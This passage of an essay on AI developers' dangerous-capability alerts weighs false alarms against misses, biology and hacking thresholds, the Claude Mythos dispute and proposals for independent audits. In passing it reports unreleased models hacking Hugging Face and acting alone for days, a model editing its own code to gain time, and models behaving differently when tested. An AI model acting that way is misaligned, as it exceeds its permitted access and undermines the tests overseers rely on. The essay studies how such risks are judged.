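| Google, April 2026 | Attackers with low to medium resources | What they could do without generative AI |

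Comparing a model with the tools available in a fixed year keeps the threshold from shifting as public tools improve. But the company will eventually credit the model with some help that people could get elsewhere. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies apply their rules correctly.

### What produces false alarms

Tests go out of date quickly. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges in Google's older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. It passed the alert threshold but, in Google's judgement, not the critical level. The older set is now so easy for the best models that it can hardly distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. An alert that depended on it would go off for every new release.

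The newer set is more reassuring, though 13 failures leave some doubt. A model that could solve a fifth of all such challenges would still fail all of 13 randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time.

Google DeepMind designed its tests to trigger early. In a talk about them, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, the speaker said the tests were "definitely not at the threshold" that would justify radical action, and that developers still needed to create tests at that threshold.

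Tests of knowledge have a similar weakness. A high score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. Google uses multiple-choice questions about biology because a model that does badly on them is unlikely to help anybody make a weapon. But a model that does well won't necessarily enable anyone to make one, since growing a virus also takes manual skill, equipment and materials.

Setting an alert threshold well below the dangerous level produces false alarms by design. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all passed Google's alert threshold for hacking, but Google found that none of them had reached the critical level. If the alerts on the earlier models are treated as predictions that the next assessment would find a model at the critical level, they were wrong. But Google claims only that the level *may* be reached, just as forecasters issue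 a tornado watch when tornadoes are possible. The alerts led to extra tests and safeguards, which are much less disruptive than an evacuation.

Many alerts mean that a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Google, for example, adds safeguards as if a model had reached a critical level when the evidence leaves that possibility open. Under this standard, poor tests lead to more alerts. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points of true ability, and a company's measurements have a standard deviation of five points. To miss a model at exactly 80 only one time in 20, the company has to declare an alert at any score above about 72. A harmless model whose true ability is 72 would then set off an alert about half the time. If better tests cut the standard deviation to 2.5 points, the company could raise its line to about 76 without missing a model at 80 any more often, and the harmless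 model would set off an alert only about 6% of the time.

### What produces misses

Testers can find only the abilities they manage to draw out. A model often does better with extra software, more computing time or a user who knows the field, so Google tries to provide this help during tests. Google acknowledges in its framework that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and gives this as a reason for caution.

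It is also hard to know which test set-up will bring out a model's full ability. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability with and without Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on reasoning. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think once the cost of the extra computing was counted, and it seemed no more capable even with a large budget. Testers who had tried only Deep Think because it sounds more powerful could have underestimated the model.

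Companies sometimes test a slightly different version of a model from the one they release. Google ran its full set of biology tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited checks on the final one, because its general tests had shown no material change in ability. That is reasonable if the general tests also detect changes in dangerous abilities.

A threshold may also describe the danger too narrowly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, objects that the High threshold for hacking requires a model to automate attacks. AI might make human hackers much more capable long before it can do that, and the threshold would miss it. In biology, the companies agree most on the need to measure how much a model helps people with little training. Yet outside testers told Google that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users,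 while its value to less trained ones was minimal and sometimes negative. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a higher threshold for help to experts or state programmes, so a model that mainly helps people with moderate training could fall between the two thresholds.

Simpler triggers require less of this judgement but make cruder errors. Under some proposals, training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would trigger an assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that this could miss small models with harmful abilities and overload testers with large, harmless ones.

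In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using another general measure, perplexity, alongside other tests as part of a plan for shared limits on very capable systems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ a great deal in what they can do when given time to reason. Outsiders also cannot check the values that OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

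A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes a low score harder to trust.

### The biology alerts

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it was "unable to rule out" that the model would significantly help people trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) drew on many kinds of evidence, including trials of people planning to acquire a weapon, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, virology problems, and attempts to evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, also without claiming proof that its model had reached the threshold.

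The following February, Hong and colleagues (2026) reported a better test, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without. In an analysis chosen after the results were known, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

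The trial is the best direct evidence, and it counts against the idea that the models of 2025 turned novices into competent virologists. It does not prove the alerts false, mainly because only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it finished. Those counts are roughly consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by almost four-fifths to AI nearly tripling it. To detect a doubling reliably, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

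The range for single tasks is also inconclusive, since it runs from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. Small gains could also add up. If someone must succeed at three tasks in a row, and AI independently makes success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three becomes 2.7 times as likely. The trial found no sign of such a gain in the share of people who finished, but it was too small to rule one out.

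The trial's conditions also differed from those in the companies' thresholds. Anthropic's threshold allows an attacker up to a year. The trial tested mid-2025 models and had results by February 2026, so its novices had less time than that. Its comparison group could use the internet of 2025, while OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023. If public information had improved by 2025, the trial would show less benefit from AI than a test using the companies' baselines. The trial did not test people with more training or models released since.

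Google has withdrawn a biology alert. At first it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. This is about as close as the public record comes to an acknowledged false alarm, and Google made both judgements itself. Google had meanwhile revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to ability in isolation. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for biology, which Deep Think had passed. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions, particularly on planning DNA cloning, and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. The alert therefore probably disappeared partly because of where Google set the threshold.

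Google also considered preliminary results from a trial of the same general design when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial with models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a trial of one model to help clear its successor risks missing a dangerous capability, because the successor may be more helpful. Google treated the trial as one signal among several.

The biology alert came back in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's blog review *Gemini 4 Argon*, states that the company cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" the critical levels for both biology and hacking. This is looser than the 2025 wording, which was that Google could not rule out that a model was *at* a critical level. Almost any strong new model could be approaching a level it has not reached, so a later test could hardly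 prove such an alert wrong.

### The cyber alerts

The record on hacking looks much more favourable to early alerts. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, the first of its models to get that rating for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested other frontier models in April and May, and by May it had found that their hacking abilities had grown faster than the earlier trend. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached Critical. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that it might have. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it had.

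OpenAI issued a precautionary alert over Astra, then confirmed it with more evidence on the same model. This is the most direct support in this record for a precautionary alert, although OpenAI ran both sets of tests. OpenAI's wording also leaves some room for judgement. Its framework requires a model to build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The September announcement describes a model that can build such attacks on unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". This may be a plain-language paraphrase, but a model that needs occasional help would fit the announcement's wording and not the framework's "without human intervention".

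The February rating has weaker support because neither the institute's tests nor the rating of Astra examined GPT-5.3-Codex, so they cannot show whether that model had the ability OpenAI feared. They do suggest that OpenAI was right about the direction of progress and that its alert, if early, was early by months.

However, almost any capability alert will eventually look right, because AI models keep improving. A company that had declared in 2020 that its models were dangerously good at hacking could also point to Astra as evidence that it was right. Tornado warnings avoid this problem because they expire, so a tornado the next day does not turn a false alarm into a hit. Capability alerts have no expiry date. Google's alert threshold comes closest to having one, because it refers to the time before the next assessment, so someone could check each flag against that assessment's result.

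In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Astra was not involved. The incident is strong evidence that some OpenAI models could by then attack a real company. But no malicious user directed them, and much of the concern about hacking ability is about people who would misuse it.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against a model acting on its own, which they thought the High rating required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The models in the July incident reportedly operated on their own for days. An alert can therefore be right about one dangerous ability and still lead to the wrong safeguards if the harm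 comes from another.

OpenAI has since declared another alert, for GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (late October 2026), Terra meets the Critical threshold and has the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. Terra costs a tenth as much as Astra per token (the unit of text by which companies charge for using a model), and OpenAI still recommends Astra for the hardest coding tasks. Because both models have the same rating, the rating doesn't show which is more dangerous when used for hacking. OpenAI released Terra to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, so much now depends on whether the protections hold.

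### Why the table stays empty

The four outcomes of an alert system are easy to define for AI capability alerts but hard to observe. An AI developer's safeguards are supposed to prevent the harm that would show the alert was right, whereas sheltering from a tornado doesn't stop it from touching down.

| | Model has the ability | Model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and effective safeguards | Hit, but no harm follows | False alarm, and no harm follows |
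| No alert | Miss, and harm may follow | Correct negative, and no harm follows |

An outsider who sees no harm after an alert cannot tell whether the warning prevented harm or was needless. A dangerous capability that triggered no alert may also stay hidden for a long time if nobody tries to exploit it. If a freely available model led to one serious attack every ten years on average, a year without an attack would still be about 90% likely. A developer could easily take that year as proof that the model was harmless.

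The base rate is also unknown. Aviation engineers can use long records to estimate how often a part will fail. For AI, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that risk estimates are mostly qualitative and that the available numbers often come from experts rather than historical data. It is therefore hard to tell whether a run of alerts reflects a growing danger or a threshold that is too easy to cross.

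Researchers can fill in parts of the table by testing models without safeguards under controlled conditions, as a laboratory trial with novices in effect does. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of a rare success rate would be slow, and developers would have newer models by the time it finished. Models that other companies release with weaker safeguards also provide some evidence, though even a similar model may differ in the ability that matters. Google's framework allows the company to consider these models when it judges how much risk its own release would add.

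Developers can monitor how many misuse attempts their safeguards block, but not how many of those attempts would have succeeded. A missed capability that leads to a serious attack will probably become public, but a false alarm may become known only if the developer keeps testing the model after the alert and publishes the result, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

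## How sensitive should AI capability alerts be?

AI developers mostly cannot count their false alarms, so the choice of threshold for capability alerts depends more on argument than on records. Most people on either side could accept the cost-loss rule, but they disagree about how much harm a missed capability or a false alarm would do, and how far to trust an alert from a company that may profit from it.

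### The case for a low threshold

The main argument for sensitive alerts is the size of the possible harm. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare AI with industries that can do critical and possibly irreversible damage. They recommend that thresholds include a margin of safety for uncertainty, and that companies be ready to refuse a release when a model gets too close to one. Most of the worrying behaviour so far has happened in tests, but they doubt anyone can foresee every form it might take elsewhere.

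*how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. This is the cost-loss rule with a probability threshold of 1%, and the threshold might be far lower for a capability that could kill thousands of people. The essay adds that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for honest alarms about things that turn out fine. If experts fear that label, they will wait for stronger evidence than the rule requires.

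Early alerts also give companies time to build and test safeguards, which takes months. A company that waits until it is sure of the danger will not have safeguards ready. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert threshold in 2025, Google wrote that a revised model might reach the critical level within months and sped up its work on safeguards. Software suppliers likewise need time to fix flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them. A company cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy.

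Unlike successive storms, each new AI model is more capable than the last, so the long run of false alarms that opponents cite does not show that the next alarm will be false. If danger begins at some unknown level of ability, every alarm below that level will be false and the next one may be true. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* rejects the opponents' reasoning, using the example of a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models. Critics of the bill had argued that people worried about each earlier size of model and each proved safe.

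A company that waits for indisputable evidence may get it only once the harm has begun. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction risk, lists small incidents such as a research model that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. The essay argues that people once expected such events to serve as warnings, yet they changed nothing.

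### The case for a high threshold

AI safeguards are a greater burden than sheltering from a tornado because they affect users for as long as they stay in place. Limits that stop attackers also tend to stop some people doing legitimate work in security or biology. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists a model's benefits and the cost of safeguards among the factors to weigh in deciding how much risk to accept. The ability that causes alarm is often also useful. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help both people who repair them and people who exploit them, and withholding the model denies it to both groups.

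False alarms may also damage the credibility of the whole field. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) predicted that if too many concerns raised in the name of preventing human extinction turned out to be unreasonable, people might come to see the subject as inflammatory. It called this a cry-wolf effect, citing Breznitz. One AI company's false alarm would also reduce trust in the others, because few people distinguish between their alerts. Similarly, a private laboratory's false earthquake alert in Sichuan could damage trust in the official network.

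The third argument has no close parallel in weather forecasting, because meteorologists do not sell the thing they warn about. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction advertise the technology's power. *against credulous ai hype* recommends reading the documents that accompany a new model as advertising for customers and investors, though it accepts that some of what they say is true. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would suit it.

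A listener can take this interest into account without dismissing the alert. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If a tester with nothing to gain issues alerts for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, its alert raises the chance to 69%. If a company that likes the publicity issues alerts for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, its alert raises the chance only to 27%, even if that alert is sincere.

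Alerts may not be good publicity for AI companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that they invite pauses and hearings just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations, and it calls them a massive failure if they are meant as marketing. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. However, a warning that frightens the public might still impress investors.

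### How much does a quiet record prove?

Listeners also judge alerts by what happens afterward, which is usually nothing. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a company's alerts being sound. If nobody did anything, serious harm would follow 30% of the alerts if they are sound, but only 2%, from other causes, if they are unsound. The company issues three alerts, adds safeguards each time, and no harm follows.

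A listener who forgets the safeguards calculates that three alerts without harm had a 34% chance of happening if the alerts were sound (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and a 94% chance if they were not. This listener's confidence in the alerts falls from 50% to about 27%. A listener who knows that the safeguards prevent nine in ten harms expects harm after only 3% of sound alerts and 0.2% of unsound ones. Three alerts without harm are then likely either way, so this listener's confidence falls only to about 48%.

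| What the listener assumes about the safeguards | Belief after three quiet alerts | Quiet alerts needed to bring belief down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| They do nothing | 27% | 7 |
| They prevent half of the harm | 39% | 15 |
| They prevent nine-tenths of the harm | 48% | 78 |

One harmful event would be much stronger evidence for either listener. It is 15 times as likely if the alerts are sound as if they are not, so it would raise belief that they are sound from 50% to 94%.

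The informed listener ends up at 48% because the quiet period is weak evidence for both sides. Sceptics can fairly object that a company could use this reasoning to defend a groundless alert indefinitely, by crediting its safeguards for every quiet month. But the quiet period doesn't support the company's claim either, so the listener needs other evidence, such as tests of the model with its safeguards removed.

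### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In 2019 OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse, then released it in stages. According to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, nothing happened after the release except that people became more curious about OpenAI's work. This quiet period is better evidence than most because the full model eventually became available, so lasting restrictions cannot explain the lack of harm. A listener can therefore use the first row of the table.

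If delaying GPT-2 was a false alarm, it did little harm at the time, since few people needed the model. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of misuse could justify a short delay. The damage to credibility has lasted much longer, as critics were still citing GPT-2 seven years later. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, however, reports that several people had asked its author whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over an early GPT model, and that the author knew of no case. Whether GPT-2 is such a case depends on whether a precaution against misuse counts as an alarm.

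In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could look for and repair flaws, but did not release the model to the public. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman then held an emergency meeting with bankers, and that regulators in Canada and Britain did the same.

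Critics disputed the evidence at once. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the test was much easier than a real attack because some of the usual protections were off. He also said that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than its predecessors. He still saw the demonstration as proof that regulation and computer security needed attention. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier told an interviewer that many smaller models were just as capable.

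*Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* reports that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known hacking benchmark, up from 66.6% for Anthropic's previous model. Newport calls this solid but incremental progress. But the share of failed tasks also halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and the benchmark can't show which description better fits the danger to real systems. Ingram argues from search speed instead of benchmark scores. Using ordinary methods, people could have found many of the flaws that Mythos found, but the search took too long to be worthwhile. A model that searches a thousand times faster changes that, even if it has no skill that a human expert lacks.

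OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the restrictions "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company, and soon afterwards OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own. In May, Marcus argued against the alarm over a chart from METR, a group that tests AI models. The chart indicated that Mythos could do programming tasks that take people 16 hours. ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) summarises his argument.

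Two months after the announcement, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that Anthropic was now selling a model it had called too dangerous to release. He described a routine of "scare, hype, release" that went back to GPT-2, and noted that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the version for general use, Claude Fable 5, put unprecedented limits on what users could do. The release therefore does not show that Anthropic had changed its mind about the danger.

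The two quiet months are also weak evidence, because only selected organisations had the model. Marcus's objections in April were stronger because they concerned the model's tests.

### Government responses in autumn 2026

By September the warnings had become much broader. People knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, that a researcher had left Anthropic saying AI might wipe out humanity, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. In the middle of the month President Trump dismissed the AI panic as a "hoax", according to PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a conservative column that approved of his response. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on developing superintelligent AI and spoke at the same Washington event as Steve Bannon, on the right.

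About three weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

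The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions, including coordinating prosecutions for the misuse of AI and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". None of the six is checking whether a company's capability alert is correct or deciding what the government should do after one.

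This doesn't fit warning fatigue well, because the government created new bodies after a year of frequent warnings. But it may have been responding to the Hugging Face break-in, public opinion or the approaching elections as much as to any alert. The bankers' meeting in April is a clearer case of officials acting on an alert about one model.

### Fatigue, disagreement and political interest

People may dismiss an alert for different reasons, and a company that wants them to listen has to know which reason applies.

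| Reason for dismissing an alert | What it looks like | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Belief falls after earlier alerts prove false | Alerts that tests later confirm |
| Warning fatigue | Attention falls as alerts accumulate, even true ones | Fewer alerts |
| Disagreement about the evidence | The listener disputes the tests, and might have done so at the very first alert | Better tests, open to outsiders |
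| Political or commercial interest | Opinions follow the speaker's interests, whatever the tests show | Probably very little |

Schneier and Newport disagreed about the evidence on one model, as did Marcus in April. In June, Marcus made a cry-wolf argument that relied on GPT-2 and the quiet since April. Altman was a competitor, and Sacks was both an investor and an official in an administration that favoured fast development. Their interests do not make them wrong, just as Anthropic's interests do not make its alerts false, but because of those interests their remarks are weak evidence of warning fatigue. The PJ Media column opened with the coming midterm elections and compared worries about AI to the Salem witch trials, and more accurate alerts would be unlikely to change its argument.

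Several critics also attack forecasts about future AI systems, which differ from capability alerts because an alert concerns an existing model that somebody can test. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a campaign group, objects to estimates of a 10% to 30% chance of human extinction and complains that nobody provides evidence for them. Jones also says the public is growing more suspicious of such claims, but gives no data.

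### Are people tiring of AI warnings?

A non-exhaustive search found no surveys or experiments on how people respond to repeated AI capability alerts. The closest work is *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a tool that warned chatbot users about individual answers, over two phases. Users became more careful with particular answers, but their general trust in chatbots did not change. Thirteen participants described the tool as something like a reminder or a safety net, and the researchers noted that the absence of a warning could make an answer seem more trustworthy. In research on alarm systems, this would count as increased reliance. If a company issues many capability alerts, officials might similarly assume that a model without one is safe.

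*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) assigned 2,610 people to see either no label or one of three labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter them. The two more explicit labels slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. As in the earthquake surveys, a change in attitude did not show that people would act differently.

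A single warning can change opinion among people who have heard few. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard, whose median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. People already familiar with the subject changed their estimates less. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles about safety changed their views little, and the study could not show that the articles had any effect.

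A weaker response to a tenth warning may therefore have nothing to do with fatigue, because a listener who accepted the first nine has less left to learn. Warnings about distant dangers also do not seem to reduce people's concern about present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which accounts of extinction risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

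Polls in September 2026 show widespread concern about AI. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% favoured a pause in development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% in that poll said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With samples of that size, the rise could easily be chance.

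These figures are evidence against a general loss of concern after many warnings. They do not measure whether people act on warnings, because supporting a slowdown in a poll requires no effort. Some of the concern also surely came from the Hugging Face incident. To test for a cry-wolf effect, researchers would have to show people a series of alerts, vary how many later proved false, and record whether people still acted on the next one. The people whose response matters most, such as security staff and officials, would be harder to recruit than the public.

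### Matching the threshold to the response

A company can respond to an alert in several ways, and under the cost-loss rule each response has its own threshold. Both sides have so far argued as though there were only one response. In an invented example, a model would do $10 billion of harm without safeguards if it has the dangerous capability. Briefing officials costs $1 million in staff time and prevents 1% of the harm, because agencies can warn likely targets. Tighter safeguards cost $300 million, mostly by blocking legitimate work, and prevent 90% of the harm. Halting the release costs $900 million in lost benefits and prevents all of it.

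| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Worth doing if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing for officials | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
| Tighter safeguards | $300 million | $9 billion | 3% |
| Halt to release, compared with doing nothing | $900 million | $10 billion | 9% |
| Halt to release, compared with tighter safeguards | $600 million more | $1 billion more | 60% |

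At a 10% chance of danger, a halt is better than doing nothing, since it prevents $1 billion of harm on average and costs $900 million. But safeguards prevent $900 million on average and cost only $300 million. A halt is better than safeguards only when the chance of danger is above 60%, because it costs $600 million more and prevents only the remaining tenth of the harm.

That result depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only half of the harm, the halt would be the better choice above 12%. If the harm were ten times larger, every threshold in the table would be ten times lower, and the halt would be worthwhile above 6%. Much of the disagreement between people like Newman, who want companies to be ready to refuse a release, and people who think safeguards are enough is about how well safeguards work and how large the harm would be. The table also rests on assumptions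 that favor a halt. A halt would prevent less harm if a rival soon released a similar model, and it would not prevent harm from a model in use inside the company, such as the models that broke into Hugging Face.

Credibility matters much more for some of these responses than for others. A developer can apply safeguards and halt its own release whether or not the public believes the alert, but a briefing works only if officials pay attention. If they ignored half of the briefings, the company would still pay for all of them, and a briefing would be worthwhile only above a 2% probability. Officials might also hear a great many alerts from several companies, which makes their situation more like that of nurses than of residents under a tornado warning. A company could therefore tighten safeguards on weak evidence without a dramatic announcement, and reserve urgent public appeals for stronger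 evidence.

Companies should still disclose weak evidence, because outsiders cannot judge a company's alert threshold if they see only the alarms above it. A company could record its precaution in a routine notice that requires no action.

Other industries set their limits in terms of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and a British limit for nuclear plants of a one in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public. They recommend that AI companies use such limits to help set capability thresholds but base decisions on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They also warn of an incentive to produce low estimates. In the example above, a company could avoid a halt by putting the chance of danger at 55%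 when the evidence suggested 65%.

### Proposals to protect credibility

Outside evaluators would address the problem of commercial interest most directly. In *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, cablepull complains that a company issuing a warning also controls the evidence, the timing and the interpretation, and that nobody else can repeat the test. Newport could not say how good Mythos was, partly because Anthropic had kept it private. In the invented example of the interested company, confirmation by a disinterested tester would raise the estimated chance of danger from 27% to 69%, or higher if the tester's judgement added to the company's instead of replacing it.

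Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check companies' claims using non-public information. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The proposal grades audits from 1 to 4 according to how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 4 would let auditors rule out serious deception, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and might benefit from more demand for such assessments.

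The proposal mainly concerns claims that a system is safe, but the same access would let auditors check claims that a model is dangerous. This matters because a company can have reasons to exaggerate a danger as well as to hide one. An audit might settle a dispute like the one over Mythos, but it would do little to persuade people whose view of AI depends on their politics.

Stating a confidence level should also help if people respond to AI alerts as they did to forecasts of freezing roads. Adding a probability to those forecasts improved decisions more than reducing false alarms did. OpenAI already makes a crude distinction when it calls a rating precautionary. A number would be more informative, but it has to answer a definite question. Big Technology argues that percentages for the chance that AI will kill everyone make guesswork look like mathematics. It would be better to estimate the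 chance that the next round of tests will place a model above a threshold, because the company can compare that estimate with the result.

Checking whether a company's probability estimates are accurate would take a long time. If it gave each of ten models a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability, and those estimates were accurate, tests would still confirm the capability in five or more models about 15% of the time. So five confirmations wouldn't be enough to show that the estimates were too low.

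Companies could also state in advance what would lead them to withdraw an alert. For example, one might promise to withdraw a hacking alert if an outside team, using the model without safeguards and with a set budget, failed to break into any of 30 protected test networks. A model that succeeded one time in ten would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time. If a condition like this had been in place in April, people could have checked the release of Fable 5 against it, and Marcus would have had less reason to link the timing to companies' shrinking AI budgets.

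A decision to withdraw an alert can go out of date, because users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The same rule would suit alerts, provided that a lapsed alert led to a new test and did not count as an all-clear.

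Reviews after the fact cost the least of these proposals and are the easiest to do badly. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after major events such as new releases and serious incidents. Reviews of incidents will mostly find misses. To find false alarms, an outside team would have to return to every alert on a fixed date, perhaps a year later, retest the old model with its safeguards off, and publish the result even if it embarrassed the company. Hawaii's investigators could explain a false alarm in detail because everyone knew within an hour that it was false, whereas most of the work of reviewing an AI alert would be finding out whether it was false.
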